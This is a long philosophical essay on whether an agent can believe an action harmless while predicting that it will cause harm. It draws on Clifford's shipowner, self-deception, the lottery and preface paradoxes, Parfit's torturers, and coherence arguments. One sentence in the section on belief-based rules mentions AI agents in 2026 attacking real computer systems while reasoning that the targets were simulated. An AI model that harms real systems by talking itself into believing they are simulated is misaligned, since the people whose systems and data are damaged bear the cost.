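# Can an agent believe an action is harmless while predicting that it will cause harm? Self-deception, motivated belief and the coherence of rational agents

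## The shipowner's belief and the terms of the question

The modern debate over the ethics of belief (whether there are rules about what people may believe, and on what grounds) goes back to a story about a shipowner by the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford. He read a paper on the subject to the Metaphysical Society, a London debating club, in April 1876, as Bivona recounts in *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*, and published it in a different form in January 1877. By the sixth of that month, The Spectator had remarked on its "unction".

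Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* opens with a shipowner about to send an emigrant ship to sea. He knows that the ship is old and not especially well built, and that it has often needed repairs. Doubts about its seaworthiness make him unhappy, and he thinks of having it overhauled, which would cost a great deal. But he tells himself that the ship has weathered many storms and will surely weather this trip too, that Providence will hardly abandon families in search of a better life, and that it is ungenerous to suspect builders and contractors of dishonesty. By the time the ship sails he has a "sincere and comfortable conviction" that it is safe, and he watches it go with a light heart. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

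Clifford finds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. He grants that the man really believed in his ship, but says he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him", because he got his belief by stifling doubts instead of investigating. By the end the owner may have been unable to think otherwise, but Clifford rejects this as a defence because the owner had knowingly worked himself into that condition.

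Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship is sound and completes this voyage and many more. He says the owner is exactly as guilty and has merely escaped discovery. Equal guilt is easier to accept for the belief than for everything else, since the owner of the lost ship has deaths to answer for and the lucky owner has none. But Clifford objects to what the owner did before the ship sailed, and until then both owners had the same evidence and did the same things.

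Clifford then states his general principle that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) adds a companion principle, in the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's wording, against ignoring relevant evidence or dismissing it too easily. The shipowner violates both Clifford's principle, which governs what a person believes at a given moment, and the companion principle, which governs how a person treats evidence over time.

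### Belief, credence, prediction and harm

To *believe* that the ship is safe is to take it to be true in a way that guides what the owner says and does. He need not be thinking about it at the time. Clifford held that a state with no influence on its holder's actions is not truly a belief.

A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. An owner who thinks the ship has a one in ten chance of sinking has a credence of 0.1 that it will sink. Philosophers disagree about whether belief or credence is more basic, but the shipowner's case does not depend on the answer.

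A *prediction* is the credence in an outcome that an agent uses in planning. An owner might tell everyone his ship is sound, yet forbid his own son to sail on it and arrange next year's accounts around the insurance payment. His plans rely on a high credence that the ship will sink, despite what he says. Clifford's owner makes no such plans. He receives the insurance money, but nothing in the story suggests that he had counted on it.

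*Evidence* is whatever the owner has that bears on whether the ship is sound. Her age, repairs and past voyages are all evidence. Of the three thoughts that comfort him, only the one about her past voyages is an argument that she is sound, and it is weak because every storm she survived also wore her down. His trust in Providence has no bearing on the state of the hull, and dismissing his suspicions about the builders and contractors removes a reason for doubt without putting any fact in its place.

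*Harm* means significant damage to somebody's interests, and an action is *harmless* if it causes none. In ordinary speech, "harmless" can mean "certainly harmless", "probably harmless" or "harmless on balance", and a shipowner could honestly accept one of these while denying another.

Finally, a *motivated belief* is one that a person holds at least partly because he wants it to be true or wants what believing it lets him do. These two motives often occur together, but they differ. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman who believes that her failing firm is recovering because she badly wants it to recover. The shipowner presumably wants his ship to be sound as well, but his belief also lets him send it out without paying for a refit. He could want to avoid that expense even if he cared nothing for the ship.

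The same author distinguishes self-deception from wishful thinking, in which the person typically has no compelling evidence against the belief, and from wilful ignorance, in which the person avoids evidence that might unsettle a comforting belief. Clifford's shipowner explains away the evidence he has and also skips the overhaul that would have given him more.

### One agent, one time, one action

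In these terms, the question is whether an agent can believe that an action is harmless and at the same time predict that it will cause harm.

Here an action is "harmless" if it will cause no significant damage to anyone, not merely if it probably won't or if its benefits outweigh the damage. An agent predicts harm if it plans with a credence above one half that the action will cause such damage. The question's other terms exclude easier cases. A shipping firm whose chairman trusts the ship while its surveyor expects it to sink is not one agent. A man who doubts the ship on Monday and trusts it on Friday does not hold both attitudes at the same time. An owner who thinks it safe to send the ship out after a refit but deadly to send it out without one is considering two different actions.

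The question is hard because belief has to guide conduct. An owner who fully believes his ship is safe acts as though it will arrive. Predicting that it will sink would lead him to act as though it won't, and it is not obvious what doing both would look like. The answer would be an easy yes if believing the ship safe only meant saying so with feeling, because anyone could say that while planning for a wreck.

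Clifford's shipowner doubts that his ship is safe before he comes to believe it, and Clifford never says that he expected her to sink once he had formed the belief. He has doubts and knows she has needed repairs, but he doesn't know that she is unsound. He is therefore not an example of someone who believes an action is harmless while predicting that it will cause harm. Retellings tend to make the case starker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* describes him as fully aware of the ship's condition and bringing himself to believe the opposite, which is much closer to such an example.

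### Possible, rational, blameworthy

Three different things might be at issue when someone protests that the owner "can't" believe that:

1. Whether the state is *possible*: can a mind hold this belief and this prediction together at all?
2. Whether it is *rational*: could an agent that reasons well be in it?
3. Whether the agent is *to blame*, for being in it or for what he does because of it.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. People make arithmetical mistakes, so a mental state can be possible without being rational. Someone can also do damage through a false belief and deserve no blame. In Van Leeuwen's example, a campaign manager hands a politician, Jeff, a credible-looking report just before a debate. If Jeff sincerely relies on it and it is false, the fault is the manager's. And even if no one could hold the belief while making the prediction, the shipowner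 could still be guilty of negligence.

A belief can be judged rational by more than one standard. It can fit the evidence badly and still serve the believer's ends. William James, in his 1896 reply to Clifford, defended some beliefs that go beyond the evidence.

Clifford's essay is mainly about blame. He assumes that a man can talk himself into sincere conviction but doesn't explain how. He sets a demanding standard of rationality, sufficient evidence, and moves almost directly from a breach of it to a moral wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the missing step. We have an epistemic obligation (one that concerns knowledge and evidence) to possess sufficient evidence for our beliefs; we have a moral obligation to meet our epistemic obligations; so we have a moral obligation to possess sufficient evidence. The argument depends on the second premise, which Clifford defends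 by arguing that no belief is private, because careless believing makes people credulous and credulity spreads. The philosopher Mike Martin replies that many self-deceptions are isolated and fairly harmless. This seems right, and it counts against Clifford's claim that believing on insufficient evidence is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone". But it does not help the shipowner, whose belief decided whether other people boarded an unsafe ship. Even moderate followers of Clifford, who relax the standard for beliefs about the milk in the fridge, keep it for beliefs with such consequences.

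### How a sincere believer can be guilty

Clifford's verdict raises a difficulty, because the owner thinks he is endangering nobody when the ship sails, and ignorance of that kind often excuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses what he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill under Mary, who falls and breaks an arm. John is hard to blame if he had no way of knowing this would happen, but much easier to blame if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread.

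The philosopher Holly Smith calls throwing away the booklet a "benighting act", meaning an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant that what he does later is wrong. Blame for the later act then derives from the earlier one. The shipowner's benighting act consists of reassuring himself and failing to order the overhaul.

But the same problem arises for the owner's earlier act of reassuring himself. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that he is to blame for it only if he was aware at the time that he was doing wrong, because blame for a benighting act requires the same awareness as blame for any other act. If he wasn't aware, we have to look for a still earlier act, and the search can stop only at something he did while consciously judging it wrong, all things considered. Such acts may be rare, in which case most ordinary blame for ignorant wrongdoing is a mistake. Clifford's story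 comes close to meeting this test, since the owner worked on himself "knowingly and willingly". But knowing that one is calming one's nerves is different from judging that one ought not to, and Clifford never says that the owner judged that, so by Rosen's standard he might well not be blameworthy.

Most philosophers take this result as a sign that the standard is too high. Alexander Guerrero holds that a person who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be blameworthy for going ahead, because people morally ought to hold back when others may get hurt. The shipowner was unsure in this way when he began to soothe himself. William FitzPatrick would blame people whose ignorance comes from vices such as laziness or self-indulgence, if we could reasonably have expected better of them. Neil Levy objects that a person who does not see his vices as vices has no reason, from his own point of view,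 to correct them. Levy also argues, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that self-deceivers are often not responsible for their state, because a strong enough desire leaves them with no suspicion that could prompt them to check. That may excuse some people, but the shipowner had the suspicion and had even thought of the remedy.

All these grounds for blame depend on the owner's past, so they apply whether or not he still expected a wreck when the ship sailed. A more direct ground would require him to have believed the voyage was harmless while predicting harm, or something close to it. Ishtiyaque Haji describes Susan, whose libertarian friends tell her that she need not pay her taxes. Their arguments do not convince her, but she wants to fit in and comes to judge consciously that she should not pay, while still believing unconsciously that not paying is wrong. If she then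 keeps the money, she acts against a belief she holds at the time, so blaming her does not require finding an earlier lapse. Haji's case concerns wrongness rather than harm, and it assumes that a person can be divided in this way.

### A rule that rewards the belief

The owner wants to do right, or at least to feel that he does. Someone like him might follow the rule "I may do it if I believe it is harmless". This is a *belief-based rule*, meaning a rule that permits an action if the agent believes it is harmless, or if the agent's credence in harm is below a set limit.

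The rule lets an agent earn permission to act without making the action safer, although it sounds modest and it is hard to see what else a person could go by. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-hundred chance of harm and the shipowner's credence in harm is one in ten. He could pay for a thorough refit, which would lower both the danger and his credence, or spend an evening on comforting thoughts, which would lower only his credence and cost nothing. The rule would permit him to sail in either case.

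The motive to believe the ship is sound is strongest in people with scruples. An owner who would never knowingly drown anyone needs that belief before he can send her out, while a ruthless owner can send her out fully expecting her to sink. The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents attacked real computer systems while reasoning that the targets were simulated.

Marine insurance has a very similar rule. Under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, quoted in the Litigation Letter's *‘Blind Eye’ Knowledge*, the insurer on a fixed-term policy need not pay for losses caused by unseaworthiness if the ship went to sea in that state "with the privity of the assured", roughly with his knowledge and consent. An owner who doesn't know that his ship is unseaworthy can therefore keep cover that he might lose if he found out. English judges have tried to close this gap. In *The Gloria* (1935), Mr Justice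 Branson thought that an owner might count as privy if he had reason to believe his ship was unseaworthy and deliberately avoided the examination that would have settled it, but not if he merely failed to take precautions. In *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)*, which reached the House of Lords in 2001, Lord Clyde required the owner to have at least a suspicion and to refuse to investigate it. Either test would cover an owner who still suspects a problem and avoids checking, but it is less clear that either would cover one who has argued himself out of the suspicion before the ship sails.

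British criminal law dealt with owners differently. A provision of 1894, printed in the Irish Statute Book as *Sending unseaworthy ship to sea a misdemeanor*, makes it an offence to send out a ship so unseaworthy as to endanger life, unless the sender proves that he used all reasonable means to make her seaworthy or that sending her in that condition was reasonable in the circumstances. The ship's master must act "knowingly" to commit an offence, but the clause on the sender does not include that word, so an owner's belief that his ship is safe is not in itself a defence.

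Clifford considered the reply that only the action is wrong, and that even a man certain of his ship should have her examined. He agreed that people need plain rules about actions, and that a convinced owner can still choose what to do. But he denied that such rules are enough, because a man who already holds the belief, or merely wishes to hold it, cannot investigate as fairly as one who is really in doubt.

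## Cases in which believing an act harmless and expecting harm do not conflict

People often sincerely call something harmless while expecting harm to follow from it, and many of them are making no mistake. Their judgment and their prediction may concern different acts or different kinds of harm, or they may be going along with a claim they don't believe. An agent whose belief and prediction do conflict could describe itself in the same words, so each of these cases needs a test to distinguish it from a real conflict.

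### A thousand acts

A pharmacist fills 1,000 prescriptions in a month. She checks each one and is 99.9% confident that it will harm nobody. Assume that the prescriptions are independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Her credence that all of them are harmless is then 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, and her credence that at least one does harm is the remainder:

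$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368, \qquad 1 - 0.368 = 0.632$$

So if belief is high credence, she believes that each prescription is harmless, but once there are 693 of them, she also thinks it more likely than not that at least one will hurt somebody.

The figure of 0.63 depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the only possible fault were a misprinted dosage table that would make every prescription wrong or none, her credence that at least one does harm would be 0.001. If she knew that exactly one prescription was wrong, that credence would be 1, although each prescription would still be 99.9% likely to be fine.

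A fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner has the same structure as that last version, and the philosopher Henry Kyburg built a paradox on it in 1961. Each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. If high credence is enough for rational belief, a person may rationally believe of each ticket that it will lose. Under the principle of *conjunction closure*, someone who rationally believes several claims may also rationally believe their conjunction. The person may then believe that every ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. Raising the required credence does not remove the paradox, because for any threshold short of 1, a large enough lottery will produce it.

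David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) is closer to the pharmacist's case. An author has checked every claim in his book and believes each one, yet writes in the preface that some errors no doubt remain. In *The Lockean Thesis*, Silva replaces the book with a woman's 1,000 independent memories of what she did last year. The woman has good reason to believe each memory and good reason to think that at least one is false. Conjunction closure would also permit her to believe that all 1,000 are true, even though she has good reason to think they are not.

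The same principle would let the pharmacist believe that the whole month's work is harmless even though her credence that it is harmful is 0.63. Whether her attitudes conflict therefore depends on how one resolves the paradoxes.

Kyburg's answer was to give up conjunction closure, and Silva describes this as a common response to both paradoxes. Small risks of error add up. Twelve independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9, have a joint probability of only about 0.28, and it is odd to say that a person should believe their conjunction when she can see that it is probably false. But people constantly reason from several beliefs together, and anyone who gives up closure has to explain when such reasoning is allowed.

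Others keep closure and restrict which highly probable claims a person may believe. Igor Douven excludes claims that belong to a set whose members undermine one another. The claims that each lottery ticket will lose form such a set, because if all the other tickets lose, the last must win. The claims that each of the pharmacist's prescriptions is harmless don't, since learning that 999 were harmless leaves her just as confident about the last, so the restriction doesn't cover her case. A worse problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* credits to Kevin Korb, is that one can combine any uncertain claim with claims about lottery tickets to make such a set, so the rule forbids every belief short of certainty.

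Hannes Leitgeb requires a belief to be stable: credence in it must stay above a threshold of at least one half whatever the person learns, so long as she did not already disbelieve what she learns. His theory preserves closure, so the pharmacist cannot believe each of the 1,000 prescriptions harmless. She would then have to believe that all of them are harmless, and her credence in that is only 0.37. She would have a high credence that each one is harmless without believing it of any of them. This seems too strict. In an example from Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin, a doctor gives a patient a one-half chance of surviving exactly one month, a quarter chance of exactly two, and so on, halving each time. She is more than 99.9% sure that he will be dead within the year, but Leitgeb's theory does not allow her to believe it.

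The pharmacist's beliefs do not conflict on Kyburg's answer or on Leitgeb's, provided that she does not also believe that the month as a whole is harmless. There would be a real conflict if she believed a particular prescription harmless and also expected it to do harm, but she cannot point to one that she expects to do harm. If she filled all 1,000 by pressing a single button, however, pressing it would be one act, and she would give a probability of 0.63 to its hurting somebody. Believing that act harmless would then conflict with her expectation of harm.

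This also exposes a weakness in belief-based rules. Such a rule, applied to one act at a time with a limit of one in a hundred, permits each prescription and therefore the whole series, even though the agent herself expects the series to injure someone.

### A small remaining doubt

A shipowner has had his ship surveyed and refitted. He believes that it will arrive safely, but if pressed, he puts the chance of a wreck at 2%. Most people would see nothing wrong with holding this belief alongside that estimate, but philosophers explain it in different ways.

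On Richard Foley's view, to believe something is to be "sufficiently confident of its truth for our attitude to be one of belief". This account of what belief is, the *threshold view*, leads to a claim about rationality that Foley named the Lockean thesis, after John Locke: believing something is rational exactly when a sufficiently high credence in it is rational. Defenders place the threshold between one half and 1, and they disagree about whether it is the same in every context. With no change in him, the owner can count as believing that his ship is safe if the threshold is 0.95 but not if it is 0.99.

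An older view sets the threshold for belief at a credence of 1. Even a 2% doubt then rules out belief, so hardly anyone has ever believed that a voyage was safe. Jonathan Roorda's objections to this view, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are hard to answer. He fully believes that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States, but he would sensibly refuse a bet that pays a dollar if this is true and costs him a million if it is false. If his credence were 1, he ought to accept the bet, and he could never lose the belief by learning something new, because the standard rule for updating credences never lowers a credence of 1.

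Other philosophers, called dualists, hold that belief and credence are distinct states with different roles. Lara Buchak supports the distinction with a case about a bus that hits a parked car at night. In one version, the blue company runs 90% of the buses in the area. In the other, two companies run equal numbers of buses, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says that the bus was blue. In both versions one should be 90% confident that the bus was blue, but Buchak argues that only the witness's testimony makes it rational to believe that it was. Courts seem to agree, since they do not convict on statistics alone. If she is right, an owner who knows only that 98% of ships like his arrive can be 98% confident that his will arrive without being justified in believing it. The case of the surveyed ship is different because the owner's confidence comes from an inspection of its hull.

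Lin and Kelly suggest that people may use quick, all-or-nothing beliefs for ordinary affairs and slower reasoning with probabilities when a decision calls for precision. The owner books his ship's next cargo because he believes the ship will arrive, and he buys lifeboats because of the 2% chance that it won't.

Whether the owner's belief conflicts with his prediction depends on what he means by "harmless" and how he acts on his estimate of the risk. If he thinks there is a 2% chance of a wreck, he contradicts himself only if he means *certainly* harmless. He can buy lifeboats and insurance while thinking a wreck unlikely, but if he is already counting on the payout, he expects one.

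Passing this test does not make the voyage permissible. With 200 people aboard, a 2% chance that everyone drowns is an expected loss of four lives, and the owner may have no right to impose that risk on them.

The choice between the two views also matters for the harder case. On the threshold view, a coherent agent whose credence in harm is 0.6 cannot believe that the act is harmless, because its credence in harmlessness is only 0.4. A dualist can at least describe an agent that has these credences and still believes the act is harmless. Lin and Kelly, however, require rational beliefs to change in step with credences.

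### Proceeding on a claim without believing it

A lawyer for a company that wants to build a factory prepares her witnesses, arguments and letters to the planners on the assumption that the factory's waste will harm nobody. Privately, she expects it to foul a village well. *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, gives the standard account of such people. For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, which a person cannot directly control. *Acceptance* is a policy of using a claim as a premise, which a person can adopt at will and for a purpose. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while believing that he did it.

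Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, extends the idea from professional roles to planning in general. People have limited time and need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves, so they make partial plans and fill them in as they go. As Bratman explains, those plans have to be consistent with one another and with what the planner believes. But practical pressures can make it reasonable to take something for granted in one context that the same person would not take for granted in another. He insists that this is neither mere supposition nor mere pretence. (Some philosophers do explain self-deception as pretence, which is a different use of the notion.)

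An agent can also accept, for the purpose of planning, that an act will cause harm while believing that it will not. An engineer believes that filling a reservoir will harm nobody, yet she draws up an evacuation plan on the assumption that the dam will burst. She does not expect it to burst, and her credence that it will may be one in a million, but she plans for it because the consequences would be terrible. Her plan alone does not show that she predicts harm, because that depends on how likely she thinks harm is.

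Not everyone agrees that acceptance can be so independent of belief. Muñoz (2017) mentions a familiar requirement that a person must believe a claim to take it for granted when reasoning about what to do. On that view, the lawyer has a different belief from the one she appears to act on, perhaps that her job requires her to argue this way. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* takes a middle position, on which acceptance is a distinct attitude with a practical role but rests on belief. Some of the dispute is verbal. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) use "accepting" for any way of regarding something as true, including assuming and imagining, so belief is one kind of acceptance. On all of these accounts, the lawyer does not believe that the waste is harmless.

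One can tell acceptance from belief by changing the context. Suppose someone offers the lawyer a house that draws its water from the village well. If she refuses it because of the waste, she only accepted the claim for the purposes of her work. If she buys the house and drinks the water, she probably believes it.

A belief-based rule does not excuse an agent who accepts that an act is harmless without believing it. Suppose a shipowner decides to "proceed on the basis" that his ship is sound, and sends it out expecting it to sink and the people aboard to drown. His attitudes do not conflict, because he never believed the ship was sound.

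### One act under two descriptions

A nurse on a ward of twenty patients knows that one of them, Mr Hall, has a dangerous allergy to penicillin. He is in bed 4, but she does not know which bed is his. She believes that giving penicillin to the patient in bed 4 will do no harm, and she predicts that giving it to Mr Hall will harm him.

Cases of this kind go back to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who observed in 1892 that a person can know that the evening star is the evening star without knowing that it is the morning star, although both are the planet Venus. How a person thinks of something affects what they believe about it. The nurse thinks of the same injection in two ways, and believes it harmless under one but expects harm under the other.

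She can be coherent. Suppose she thinks Mr Hall is equally likely to be in any of the twenty beds, that penicillin would harm him with a probability of 0.9, and that it would harm nobody else. Her credence that an injection given to the patient in bed 4 would do harm is then one twentieth of 0.9, or 0.045, while her credence that an injection given to Mr Hall would do harm is 0.9. These credences can differ without violating any law of probability, because for all she knows the patient in bed 4 is somebody else.

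Philosophers often model a belief as a set of possible worlds, the ways things might be if the belief were true. Mr Hall is in another bed in some of the worlds that the nurse's information leaves open, so a model that uses those worlds can represent her two attitudes. The model has more difficulty with logically equivalent sentences. They are true in exactly the same worlds, so they count as one belief in the model, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who has not noticed the equivalence might believe one and not the other. Some philosophers conclude that people believe sentences, not sets of worlds. Most formal theories instead assume that a rational agent sees every logical consequence at once, although no actual agent does.

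Words such as "I", "here" and "this" can produce the same effect. Suppose a signalman has his hand on the lever for the north junction but doesn't realize it. He believes that pulling this lever is harmless, and he predicts that pulling the lever for the north junction will derail the express. He could know everything in the railway's manuals and still not know which lever he is holding.

We can test whether ignorance explains the two attitudes by telling the agent that both descriptions fit one act. When the nurse learns that Mr Hall is in bed 4, her credence that the injection will cause harm rises from 0.045 to 0.9, so she puts the syringe down. If she still called the injection harmless while expecting it to harm him, ignorance of who he was would no longer explain it. She may still be to blame for negligence because she didn't check the chart.

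### Harm to someone, harm on balance and harm done together

Someone can call an act harmless and still expect it to cause harm, even under the same description, if "harmless" means harmless on balance and "harm" means harm to particular people. *What We Together Do*, a 1988 draft by Parfit, weighs an act's good and bad effects by multiplying each by its probability and subtracting the bad total from the good. If an act has an even chance of saving twenty people and a 20% chance of killing five, its expected value is 10 minus 1, or nine lives saved. If the five deaths were certain, the expected value would still be five lives saved, and a person might call the act harmless on balance while being sure that it would kill five people. Asking him whether anyone in particular will be worse off would show whether he is contradicting himself. If he names the five, he meant that the act was harmless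 on balance, but if he says that nobody will be worse off, his beliefs do conflict.

Parfit imagines two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. In the ordinary sense, each man harms him. But neither shot leaves him worse off than he would have been without it, and Parfit thinks that for moral purposes "harm" should mean making things worse. One of the gunmen could therefore predict that his bullet will go through Parfit's heart and still believe that he does no harm in this sense. That would not clear him of blame if the two had agreed beforehand to shoot, because each would have made it more likely that the other would shoot, and the agreement would have made things worse.

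Parfit's best-known example, the Harmless Torturers, divides the harm among many people (*Reasons and Persons*, 1984). In the "Bad Old Days", a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

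One of these men can believe that his own button press is harmless and predict with complete confidence that a thousand people will be in agony by evening, because the prediction is about the effect of a thousand presses together. The pharmacist's case is different because she thinks that one of her prescriptions may well do serious damage, though she does not know which, whereas no single torturer's press does serious damage to anybody.

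Whether the torturer's belief is true depends on whether a pain can get worse without the sufferer being able to notice. Parfit argues that it can, using an example in which a thousand thirsty men share water from a cart. Going from a tenth of a pint each to a full pint takes 900 steps, each too small to notice. If an unnoticeable step never relieves thirst, and if "at least as bad as" carries over from one step to the next, then the full pint relieves no more thirst than the tenth did, which is absurd. Parfit therefore accepts imperceptible harms and benefits. On this view, each torturer adds a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand victims, which comes to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one.

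If harm means significant damage to somebody's interests, the torturer can still call his button press harmless, because it leaves no single victim significantly worse off. That makes the definition a poor guide to what is permissible. In 1984 Parfit preferred to say that each torturer acts wrongly as one of a group that together inflicts great suffering, because this holds even if imperceptible harms do not exist. By 1988 he had changed his mind and thought that the effects of single acts were enough to make them wrong. He imagines a torturer's nephew who visits on a holiday and presses the button when the machines are already half primed. It makes no difference to the victims whether other torturers or a flash of lightning primed the machines, and Parfit thinks the objection to the nephew's act is the same in both cases. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan 2021) describes a variant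 in which each torturer inflicts a small but perceptible harm on many people, so he cannot say that nobody would notice.

The key question for such an agent is what would change if it alone held back. A Harmless Torturer can consistently answer that no victim would feel any better while expecting all of them to suffer. If he answers that someone would escape serious injury, he is predicting harm from his own act.

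### The case that remains

These readings leave a narrower case, in which an agent believes, and does not merely accept, that an act is harmless but also predicts that the same act will do harm. The agent knows that it is the same act and means the same thing by "harm" throughout. If its mind is divided, as some theories of self-deception propose, it might keep the belief in one part and the prediction in another. An agent without this division would have to use both in making the same decision.

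## Why a coherent agent cannot hold both about one act

Suppose a shipowner believes that a voyage is harmless and also predicts that it will drown people. He means the same voyage and the same kind of harm both times. The argument that he cannot be coherent has four premises:

1. He predicts harm, so the credence in harm that he plans with is above one half.
2. He believes that the voyage is harmless, and a rational belief needs a credence above one half.
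3. His belief and his plans draw on a single set of credences.
4. In a coherent set of credences, the credence in harm and the credence in no harm add up to 1.

If an agent's credences that an act will cause harm and that it will not are both above one half, they add up to more than 1, so the agent is not coherent.

Premise 4 follows from two laws of probability. A claim that must be true has a probability of 1, and when two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The voyage must either do harm or not, and it cannot do both. If H is the claim that it will do harm, then

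$$P(H) + P(\text{not } H) = P(H \text{ or not } H) = 1$$

Premise 1 only repeats what "predicts" means here, and premise 3 is false of a person whose mind is divided. Premise 2 is more open to dispute, because dualists treat belief and credence as distinct states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) presents a defence of it that Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst developed from work by Carl Hempel. Let a true belief be worth R, a false belief be worth −W, and suspended judgment be worth nothing. Someone whose credence in a claim is p then expects believing it to be worth

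$$pR - (1-p)W$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than W/(R + W). If a false belief is at least as bad as a true one is good, this threshold is at least one half. Suppose that R is 1, W is 2 and the owner's credence in a harmless voyage is 0.4. Believing it harmless is then worth 0.4 − 1.2, or −0.8, so by his own estimate he would do better to suspend judgment. A dualist can accept this reasoning, since it does not identify belief with credence. Buchak's bus case doesn't tell against it either, because it suggests only that a high credence may not be enough for belief, not that a low one is.

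The defence depends on how the owner values truth and error. If R were 2 and W were 1, the threshold would fall to one third. Credences of 0.4 and 0.6 would both exceed it, so he would do best to believe both that the voyage is harmless and that it will do harm. Since one of those beliefs must be false, this result seems a better reason to reject those values of R and W than to accept both beliefs.

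### Two bets and a certain loss

Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 used an argument about betting to explain why anyone's credences should obey the laws of probability. The argument assumes that a person with a credence of 0.90 in a claim regards 0.90 as a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose the owner has a credence of 0.90 that the voyage will do harm and 0.90 that it won't, and a bookmaker sells him a bet on each.

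| | The voyage does harm | The voyage does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on harm, bought for 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Bet on no harm, bought for 0.90 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| Total | −0.80 | −0.80 |

He has paid 1.80 for two bets, exactly one of which will pay 1, so he loses 0.80 whatever happens to the ship. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. A smaller conflict between credences also guarantees a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation pays 1.02 for a certain return of 1. If the two credences add up to less than 1, the bookmaker can still guarantee the person a loss by buying the bets instead of selling them.

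The main objection to the betting argument is that it shows a practical fault, not an epistemic one. The owner could refuse to bet, or never meet a bookmaker. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, a bookmaker who took the other side of the same bets would give him a sure gain, and someone might offer a prize for incoherence. None of this would make his opinion of the ship any better or worse. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, accepts the objection and thinks the argument shows at most that incoherence is imprudent.

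One reply, which goes back to Ramsey, is that the loss only reveals a conflict that exists without any bookmaker. If the owner buys a bet on harm for 0.90, he gains 0.10 if there is harm and loses 0.90 if there isn't. Selling a bet on *no* harm for 0.10 has the same results. But he finds the purchase fair when he values it using his credence in harm, and he expects to lose 0.80 on the sale when he values it using his credence in no harm. He therefore values the same deal in two ways, depending on how it is described. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, defends a related reply, on which incoherent credences justify treating a set of bets as fair when it cannot be.

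Critics answer that credences alone don't determine what a bet is worth to someone, because that also depends on his preferences, and that someone might have credences that don't affect his choices. This is a serious problem for a general proof that incoherence is irrational. It matters less for the owner, because a prediction here means a credence he uses to plan.

### The same fault without money

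Joyce replaces the betting argument with one about accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. One way to measure inaccuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the average squared distance between each credence and the truth.

Take the owner with 0.90 on each side. Whichever way the voyage ends, one of his credences is off by 0.10 and the other by 0.90:

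$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.10^2 + 0.90^2\right) = 0.41$$

If he had held 0.50 on each side, his score would have been 0.25, again whatever happened. So he can tell before the ship sails, without learning anything new about it, that a different pair of credences would be more accurate. Joyce's own example has credences that add up to less than 1, with 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its denial. They score 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 are more accurate in both cases, scoring 0.09 and 0.49.

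Joyce's proof covers every measure of accuracy that meets a set of general conditions, not just the Brier score, so anyone who rejects the result has to say which condition is wrong. Without that generality, a critic could object that the Brier score was picked because it gives this result. Joyce makes that objection to an earlier version of the argument by Roger Rosenkrantz.

Neither argument shows that every incoherent person is unreasonable. Someone who is unsure of a mathematical theorem is incoherent, because he gives less than full credence to something that must be true, but it would be harsh to call him irrational for not seeing the proof. The owner, however, needs no proof to see that a voyage cannot both harm people and harm nobody.

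### Why he cannot expect the evidence to reassure him

An owner who accepts all this may hope to escape the conflict by looking for more evidence. Suppose his credence in harm is 0.40, and a survey of the hull will move it either to 0.70 or to 0.10, with equal chances. The average of his possible future credences is

$$0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.40$$

which is the credence he already has. The numbers could not have come out otherwise. Let E be a bad result from the survey. The laws of probability require that

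$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

where P(H | E) is his present credence in harm on the supposition that E is true. According to the standard rule for updating, *conditionalization*, this is also the credence he should adopt if he learns E and nothing more. The right-hand side is therefore his expected future credence, and it equals his present one. The essay *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, on the web forum LessWrong, calls this principle "Conservation of Expected Evidence".

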